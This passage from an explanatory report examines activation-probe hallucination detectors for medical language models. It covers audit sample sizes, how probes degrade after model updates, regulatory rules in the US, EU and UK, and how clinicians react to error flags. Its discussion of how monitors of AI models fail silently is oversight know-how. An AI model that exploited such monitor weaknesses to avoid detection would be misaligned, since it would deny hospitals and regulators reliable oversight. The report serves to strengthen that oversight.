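n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected sensitivity, m is the acceptable margin and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, clinicians must grade about 4,900 answers to find that many. At two minutes each, this would take 164 hours. The false-flag rate needs no extra work, because the sample would also contain nearly 4,700 correct answers, enough to estimate it within about 1.4 points.

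Asgari and colleagues measured a summariser that hallucinated in 1.47% of sentences. At that rate, a hospital would have to check about 16,700 sentences, or nearly 580 notes, to find 246 errors. Separate estimates for five specialties would take five times as much work. If the hospital accepted a margin of 10 percentage points, it would need 62 errors, or about 1,240 answers, per specialty.

The hospital has to grade unflagged answers to find the errors the detector missed, which limits how much work it can save by grading a larger share of the flagged answers, where errors are more common. For the earlier example detector, which flagged 386 of 1,000 answers and caught 40 of 50 errors, even the best mix of flagged and unflagged answers would require about 4,500 grades. Planting errors would require much less grading but has the limits already described.

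### After a model update

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's hidden states, and an update can change those states even if the model's answers look similar. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models of about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied 12 kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, and about 14% of the fine-tuning tests ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

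Even when AUROC falls only slightly, a detector can miss many more cases. For the probes that detected harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A hospital should therefore recheck the results at its own threshold after each update.

Duan did not test a hallucination probe, and the results varied widely between tasks, with large drops in 57% of tests for personal information and 8% for refusal. Even the refusal result may not be reassuring, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same refusal dataset and found that fine-tuning lowered AUROC by roughly 0.08 to 0.10 on a 3-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on just 256 examples lowered it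 by 0.08.

The damage can often be repaired. Duan ran the same ungraded texts through the old and new models and fitted a mapping from the new hidden states back to the old ones, so that the original probe could score the converted states. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or scored above 0.70. The method requires a copy of the old model, so whoever runs the system needs to keep one.

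After a model update, a hospital can first test the probe on answers it has already graded, by passing them through the updated model and checking whether the probe still separates right from wrong. If it doesn't, the probe needs repair or retraining. Even if it does, clinicians still have to grade a fresh sample, because the updated model may make different errors. A hospital that switches to an entirely different model needs a new probe and a new silent trial.

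### When only the vendor has the hidden states

A hospital can measure the detector's performance without access to the model's hidden states. If the vendor supplies a score with every answer, the hospital can grade a sample of answers and calculate the detector's sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration. The hospital should choose the sample itself and keep it from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the detector to it. The hospital can also train a text classifier on the graded answers to test whether the vendor's scores add information beyond the text, though 246 errors would allow only a rough comparison.

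The contract would need to guarantee these scores, version numbers and notice of updates. It should also let the hospital repeatedly submit a fixed set of a few hundred texts for scoring. The same model and probe should give each text almost the same score every time, so a sudden change across the set would reveal an unannounced update.

Without access to the hidden states of the vendor's model, the hospital cannot train a better probe, test a repair after an update or investigate why the detector passed "once a day". An independent auditor could do this work on the vendor's computers, or the vendor could run tests that the hospital specifies. Running a separate open-weight detector on the vendor's text would check the answers but not the vendor's probe. Whether a vendor has to allow any of this depends partly on how regulators classify the product.

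Few small hospitals could grade 4,900 answers alone. Ten hospitals with the same product could grade about 490 each and share the results, provided they used the same version and threshold. The combined figure would be precise, but each hospital would have only about 25 errors of its own. With so few, a hospital could notice that the detector had failed badly on its patients, but could not tell whether it caught 70% of errors or 80%.

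## What do regulators expect of such a safeguard?

A hallucination detector is usually one part of a larger product, and regulators assess the product. None of the rules described below sets a threshold for AUROC, calibration error or the share of flags that are correct. The evidence a developer must provide depends first on whether the product counts as a medical device, which the United States and the European Union define differently.

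The texts also differ in legal force. A statute or an EU regulation binds developers. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, and developers may usually comply with the law in other ways. A proposal or discussion paper has no legal effect unless a regulator or legislature acts on it.

### Four criteria in US law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

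1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
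4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. It is final but not binding.

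The chest X-ray system described earlier fails the first criterion because it analyses images. A probe in a text-only product probably meets it. Researchers often call the hidden states that a probe reads "signals", but the FDA uses that word for measurements of the body or of samples taken from it.

Record summaries and guideline searches have a better chance of exemption from device regulation than answers from the model's memory. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include patient summaries such as discharge papers, tools that match a patient's details to guidelines, and drug recommendations consistent with the current approved label. In another FDA example, a program summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis. The agency would regulate it as a device if nobody could verify that the information behind the suggestion came from accepted sources. A methotrexate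 dose recalled from training has the same problem because nobody can verify its source.

The third criterion is also a problem because, in the FDA's view, software that gives a specific treatment directive does not meet it. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. "Once a week" might qualify, since patients with psoriasis or rheumatoid arthritis usually have no other appropriate schedule. The agency could withdraw this enforcement policy, whereas the exclusion itself is in the statute.

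### Is an error score a basis for a recommendation?

A detector seems most likely to help with the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends four things to satisfy it, and the right-hand column below gives an assessment of what an error score would contribute to each.

| What the FDA recommends | What an error score contributes |
|---|---|
| State the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for | Nothing |
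| Identify the medical information the software needs, and the quality required | Nothing |
| Describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation | The detector's own test results, which cannot replace the model's |
| Show relevant patient details and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing data | Possibly a warning that the answer is doubtful |

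Even the last row is uncertain. The FDA's examples of unknowns are inputs that are missing, corrupted or unexpected, whereas the score describes doubt about the output. A developer could argue that the score belongs with these unknowns, and the guidance allows alternative approaches. Any alternative must still let the professional review the basis for the recommendation.

Suppose one product answers "15 mg once a day" and adds that the answer has a 73% chance of error. The doctor knows to be careful but has nothing to review. Another product answers "15 mg once a week", shows the relevant passage of the drug label, and notes that the patient's record contains no recent kidney test. The doctor can compare the dose with the label and order the test. The second product needs no detector and comes much closer to meeting the criterion.

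Software can be well validated and still fail the FDA's criterion that health professionals be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA treats it as a device because users cannot see which inputs it considered, how independent the test data were or which variables most influenced the recommendation. In another example, software ranks depression treatments using published studies but fails the criterion because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. Adding a highly accurate probe to either product would not supply the missing information.

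A detector can help indirectly by triggering a search when the error score is high. If the software then shows the doctor the passage it found, that passage can serve as a basis for the recommendation. Highlighting a doubtful word beside its source helps for the same reason.

A low error score could have the opposite effect, because a message such as "checked, low risk of error" encourages the doctor to rely on the software, which the fourth criterion is meant to prevent. The FDA also wants software to avoid information overload and put the details most relevant to the decision first. The example detector that raised about ten false flags in each clinical note would do badly by that standard. The agency says some developers may need usability tests to check whether professionals can review the basis for the software's recommendations, and a product with a detector is a good candidate for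 such tests.

### Urgent decisions and patients

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, increases when people must act urgently. Software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is therefore regulated as a device, while software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of one can be exempt.

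An error score does not change this result because it does not give the doctor more time. The distinction is hard to apply to a general medical chatbot, which might receive a routine question about weekly methotrexate and then one about treating an overdose. The FDA's list of devices includes software that assesses the likelihood of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and indicates an antidote. To stay within the exemption, a developer would need to define the chatbot's purpose narrowly and keep it from answering such urgent questions.

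The exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals, so software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Under separate policies, the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The FDA gives the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose, which is a device because the user is not a professional and the decision is urgent. The insulin questions that Healey and colleagues asked chatbots while posing as caregivers resemble this example, though whether a general chatbot is a device also depends on what its developer intends it for.

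### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not propose a policy change and does not set expectations for evidence. The paper also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to adopt the ideas.

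The paper arranges functions on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid and advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose ranks high, even though both are only information. An answer giving a methotrexate dose would probably rank high too, because it directs an action that can kill.

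Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive in the FDA's view. By the same reasoning, a warning beside "15 mg once a day" would not make that answer less directive. Any benefit from the detector would have to come from people acting on wrong answers less often.

*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the agency is also considering whether patients face greater risk because they are less able to judge an output. The summary raises a similar question about generalists using a tool in place of specialists. That question is relevant to OpenEvidence, which clinicians often ask about fields other than their own. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA links a user's ability to evaluate an output to the independent-review criterion.

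Another law firm's alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the grid does not settle which functions are devices, how its positions correspond to the existing device classes, or how much evidence each position would require.

### Testing before and after sale

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to premarket evidence, modelled on how doctors are assessed. It begins with benchmark tests and then confirms performance in more realistic clinical settings. Innolitics lists ten areas for the benchmarks, several of which directly concern hallucination.

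The most relevant area covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. It treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, which would include an answer based on the clinic's outdated methotrexate protocol. A second area tests dosing by weight and kidney function. A third repeats and rephrases questions to see whether the answers stay the same. A model that wrongly answered "once a day" every time would pass that third test, so a test of knowledge is also needed.

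The FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure, and sending too many patients to emergency care as a harm. This limits how far a developer can rely on withholding answers. In the earlier example with 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the threshold that caught 80% of the errors also withheld 39% of all answers, most of which were correct.

The test would apply to the finished product as people will use it, not only to the underlying model. For a product with a detector, that would mean testing the model, probe, threshold and warning together. A vendor could not rely on an AUROC measured on another model. The developer would set the methods and pass marks in advance. The graders, including any language model used as one, would be independent of both the developer and the company that made the underlying model.

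Setting the pass marks may be the hardest part. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device-regulation specialist objects that developers normally derive pass marks from a product's design requirements, and that the FDA has not discussed how to write such requirements for software with variable outputs. When a question has no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician". This comparison could show that the whole product was good enough, but a developer would have to repeat the test with the detector switched off to learn what the detector contributed.

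Clinical confirmation could take five forms: retrospective tests on real patient inputs, shadow deployment, encounters with trained actors, clinicians' judgments of real cases, and prospective studies. Shadow deployment is the silent trial a hospital could run for its own audit. The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study.

After sale, developers might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that earlier guidance already allowed such a trade, but that the FDA has been reluctant to make it.

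"Machine-based supervisory agents" might be able to do part of the monitoring. A hallucination detector could, for example, show that the average error score has risen since last month. But Duan's experiments suggest caution, because a model update can damage the probe at the same time as it changes the answers. The average score could then stay level while the answers got worse, and only a graded sample of answers would reveal the decline.

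The developer of a medical product often does not control the underlying model, so the FDA also asks how developers should detect changes made by the model's supplier. It suggests that the supplier could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file describing the model. According to Innolitics, the FDA's list of what the file might cover includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, commitments to announce updates and the availability of audit logs, but not access to hidden states. A hospital would not see the file, so it would still need its own contract terms on scores, versions and updates.

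### What doctors, hospitals and companies want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by the regulatory affairs society RAPS. Much of the disagreement is about who should carry the burden of proof.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It worries that, without these, a small change in how a product is described could greatly change how it is regulated. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency".

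The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default, and wants the FDA to ask whether an output is "subject to adequate safeguards before it influences a clinical decision". A developer could present a hallucination detector as one of those safeguards. On present evidence, that argument would be weak for a detector that only displays a warning, since a patient may have no way to check a dose, for example. It would be stronger if the system withheld the answer and passed the question to a pharmacist. The Chamber also argues that safeguards alone should not determine whether software is a device, which suggests that adding a detector should not change the software's device status.

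*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is largely true for probes on closed models, though local testing remains necessary whoever is responsible for it.

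Before the paper came out, the AMA, which represents US physicians, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. In response to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices, the manufacturers' group AdvaMed called existing quality-system rules "robust" and warned against duplicating them, Healthcare Dive reported. In response to the same request, hospitals asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and address gaps in infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7.

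The FDA has not yet turned the paper into policy. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the comments would inform future guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. Until then, the Cures Act and the existing device rules still apply.

### Transparency in US record systems

The 2024 HTI-1 rule, from the US federal office for health information technology, covers some software that the FDA does not regulate. It requires developers of certified electronic record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, training data, known risks and results on outside data. The rule's definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to cover many language-model features, and arguably a probe that helps a clinician decide whether to trust an answer.

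These disclosures would help a hospital ask the right questions about a detector, but the rule does not set a standard of accuracy. It applies to tools that the record-system developer supplies, so a chatbot that a doctor opens in a separate browser window may fall outside it. The same office proposed removing these requirements in December 2025, so a hospital should check the rule's current status before relying on it in a contract.

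### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the fourth US criterion. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software with a medical purpose for individual patients is a device even if a doctor can review every step of its reasoning. Software that only stores records or searches general literature can be exempt from the definition, but a product that recommends a methotrexate dose for a particular patient would probably be a device.

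Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Wrong methotrexate schedules have killed patients, so a developer would struggle to defend a low class for a dosing tool. Every class from IIa upwards requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets the rules.

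The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, builds on this classification. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Most clinical decision software in class IIa or above is therefore high-risk. The Act also lists some healthcare uses as high-risk, including AI for emergency triage. A record summariser that is not a device and does not perform a listed use would generally not be subject to the high-risk duties.

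The detector could itself count as a safety component under the EU AI Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, defines this as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health. A probe that blocks dangerous doses performs a safety function. In practice, the developer would include it in the assessment of the whole device.

Developers of high-risk systems have several duties that affect a detector:

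- They must manage risks throughout the product's life and test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- They must design it to keep logs.
- They must tell the organisation using it how accurate it is, what its known limits are and how to interpret its output.
- They must design it so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output.
- They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and consistency for its purpose.

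An error score could support both transparency and oversight, but only if users can interpret it. Raw scores as poorly calibrated as those from Mishra and colleagues' probes would not be enough. The developer would need to correct the scores, state which kinds of text the correction holds for, and explain how many flags are likely to be false. The Act does not specify how many false flags are acceptable.

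Hospitals also have a duty to assign oversight to people with suitable competence and authority, follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system works. If the developer's safety case depends on the detector, a hospital that switches it off because of too many alarms could be failing to follow those instructions.

These high-risk duties are law but do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and the 2028 date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so the delay doesn't allow a developer to sell a dosing tool that hasn't been assessed.

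A developer can put the evidence for both the device rules and the AI Act in one technical file, and the notified body can assess it in one procedure. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. A developer planning for 2028 therefore needs to track that proposal as well as the current text.

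Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required suppliers of general-purpose models to give developers who build on them documentation about the models' capabilities and limits. This duty does not include providing hidden states, so a European hospital using a closed model has the same access problem as an American one.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Many decision-support products fall into class I under these rules, so their manufacturers can register them without an outside assessment. The same product may therefore face a stricter examination in Germany than in England. In September 2025 the regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare, but the commission's work does not itself change developers' obligations.

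NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices, whereas simple transcription may not qualify. Manufacturers and NHS organisations in England must also follow two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, which require a clinical safety officer and a log of hazards and the measures that control each one. A methotrexate error in a summary would be an entry in that log, and a detector could be one of its controls. The NHS organisation would have to judge whether the detector works in its own clinics, rather than copy the manufacturer's entry.

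### The detector as a risk control

Device makers generally manage hazards with ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Lenz sees the same two quantities in the FDA's grid, because wrong outputs are more likely to cause harm when software acts with less oversight. A hallucination detector can reduce the probability that a wrong dose reaches a patient, but not the severity of an overdose.

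The standard ranks controls in order of preference: safe design, then protective measures, then warnings and training for the risk that remains. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is in the last group. A detector that withholds a doubtful dose is a protective measure, and a flag on a particular answer is closer to an alarm.

A safer design for methotrexate would take the schedule from a drug reference and let the language model write only the surrounding explanation. Innolitics describes a similar design in UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, which puts a conversational model around a fixed protocol. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, summarises earlier FDA advice that manufacturers should consider whether generative AI suits the intended use at all and whether it could provide misinformation. A regulator could reasonably ask why a developer chose to detect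 invented doses when a simpler design would prevent them.

If a detector is still needed, the developer has to show that it works as designed and that it reduces the risk. The first part is ordinary software testing, which checks whether a score above the threshold always produces a flag and what the doctor sees if the detector crashes. If the answer appears without a flag after a crash, the doctor can't tell that the detector failed rather than found no problem. The system should withhold the answer or label it as unchecked.

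The second part requires the detector's sensitivity to dangerous errors, because an average over all errors could hide a failure on doses. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points at a 5% error rate takes about 4,900 graded answers, as calculated earlier. Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of hallucinations in clinical notes were major. If the same share of errors were major here, estimating sensitivity to major errors with the same precision would take about 11,200 answers.

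The developer must also look for risks that the detector creates. False flags can delay treatment, and withheld answers can send a doctor to a worse source. Doctors can also become less careful with answers that aren't flagged. Suppose that, without a detector, doctors notice half of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, so 25 go unnoticed. At the strict threshold in the earlier example, the detector flags 16 of the 50 and misses 34. If doctors catch every flagged error and still notice half of the others, only 17 go unnoticed. But if they come to trust unflagged answers and notice just 20% of the errors among them, 27 go unnoticed, which is more than without the detector.

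The threshold that catches 40 of the 50 errors is safer in this respect, because at most 10 errors would get past doctors who checked only the flagged answers. But they would have to check all 386 flagged answers properly, and 346 of those flags are false. A developer therefore cannot show from the detector's scores alone that the risk has fallen. The developer also needs evidence from tests in which people read the flags, with the same threshold and display that the product will use.

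## How would clinicians respond to the flags?

No published study appears to have presented clinicians with flags computed from a language model's hidden states. The nearest evidence is by analogy, from prescribing alerts, experiments in which an AI system gave doctors wrong advice, and clinics in Nairobi where a language model reviews clinicians' decisions.

Even research on showing clinicians an AI system's level of certainty is limited. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published between June 2013 and May 2025. Two tested a display of the system's certainty, three used language models, and two took place in real clinical settings.

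### Four possible outcomes

A right answer without a flag needs no response. The table shows the other cases for the methotrexate question.

| Outcome | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Right flag, heeded | The detector flags "once a day", and the doctor looks up the dose | A short delay |
| Right flag, ignored | The detector flags "once a day", and the doctor prescribes it anyway | An overdose |
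| False flag | The detector flags "once a week" | Wasted time, a delayed or wrongly changed prescription, and less attention to the next flag |
| Missed error, no flag | "Once a day" appears without a warning | An overdose, which the doctor might have prevented by checking more carefully |

An ignored flag usually leaves the patient no worse off than having no detector. False flags and missed errors can do new harm.

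Doctors who know that software checks every answer may assume that an unflagged answer is correct. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment with physicians, did not tell participants whether anyone had tested its AI system. The paper suggests they probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. Experience could strengthen such an assumption. If a model is usually right, most unflagged answers are right too, and a doctor who has seen fifty of them has little reason to check the next one.

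In one of the two certainty studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, showing clinicians the system's certainty improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the system reported high certainty. The absence of a flag could have a similar effect.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Doctors dismiss most of the allergy and drug-interaction warnings they get from prescribing software. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites override rates of 49% to 96%. The systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports rates above 90% for drug-allergy alerts in current systems. At two university hospitals, doctors overrode 1,183 of 1,302 such alerts. At two large academic centres, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

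The review attributes the high rates to alerts that are not specific enough. Many overrides are therefore reasonable, for example when the patient has since taken the drug safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, leading clinicians to dismiss correct alerts too.

According to the allergy review, fatigue from one type of alert may also make doctors less responsive to other types. Poor hallucination flags could therefore make doctors more likely to ignore the drug-interaction alerts that a hospital already relies on.

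A detector that catches more errors can prevent fewer of them if doctors ignore more of its flags. If doctors heeded 10% of flags from a detector that catches 40 of 50 errors, they would act on about four errors. If they heeded half of the flags from a stricter detector that catches only 16, they would act on eight. These response rates are assumptions, but a hospital could measure its own.

### When the advice is wrong

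If the detector misses an error, only the doctor's judgement can prevent it from affecting the patient's care. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how errors in a model's suggestions affect doctors' diagnoses. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI use, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

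About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Training did not make the physicians immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped.

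Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A detector that raises no flags over a long run of correct answers might build trust in the same way.

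Other clinicians rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. Doctors this sceptical are fairly safe from AI errors that a detector misses, but they might also ignore its flags.

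Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the same two rates in 46 dermatology physicians using a language model that cites its sources, and found 64% and 65%. The tasks and systems differed, so we can't tell from the comparison why the two groups behaved so differently. The difference suggests that a hospital should measure how its own staff respond.

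### Whether explanations help

Showing a doubtful claim beside its source lets physicians check the claim, but the source can also mislead them. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians first answered a question alone. They then saw the model's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

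Those mistakes were strongly associated with whether physicians thought a citation supported the model. When the physician was right and the model wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a passage that only mentions "methotrexate 15 mg" could reassure a doctor about "once a day", so the software should show the part of the source that gives the schedule.

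Studies of other explanations have had mixed results. The review by Jackson and colleagues included 13 studies that measured the effect on clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

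Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model: a diagnosis without an explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without AI, and 7 points higher than with the unexplained diagnosis.

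Radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as without an explanation (25% to 31%). These figures don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned (80% of cases compared with 75%), so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. With the ranked list, radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, so listing alternatives did not make them more sceptical.

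Patients may need a different display from doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.

Most explanations in these studies supported the AI's answer, whereas an explanation for a flag would cast doubt on it. Such an explanation could help a doctor reject "once a day". But a persuasive explanation for a false flag could lead the doctor to change a correct dose, so tests of flags with explanations should include false flags.

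### Showing people the uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ways of displaying uncertainty to laypeople rather than clinicians. The 192 participants were US residents with a university degree, experience of language models and no medical job. Each saw eight difficult medical questions with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

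The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
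| Scores for reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays reduced agreement with wrong answers, and the small differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Shading words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, possibly because the unshaded words looked safe. The reasoning diagram led participants to check less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web less often.

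The uncertainty scores came from token probabilities and the model's stated confidence, which are often weak signals of error. The team deliberately did not select answers where the scores worked well. A more accurate detector might have helped people more. But the results show that adding uncertainty information does not by itself make people more careful, and that people can rely on a detailed display instead of checking the answer.

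The wording of a flag also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which beginning answers with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong ones, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A hospital could cheaply test several phrasings before choosing one.

### Coloured alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses graded alerts in daily practice. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the record to GPT-4o at several points in a visit. The clinician then sees a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell they can choose to open, or a red pop-up they must acknowledge. The alerts concern the clinician's own decisions, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, rather than a model's hallucinations. They come from GPT-4o's review of the record, not from hidden states.

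In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to the alerts and ran the tool for the rest without showing them the alerts. Independent physicians then rated a sample of visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

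The alerts had much less effect at first. In the opening month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Early on, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their response rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

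The table shows how often the physician raters found an error, according to the last colour the tool assigned in each category.

| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

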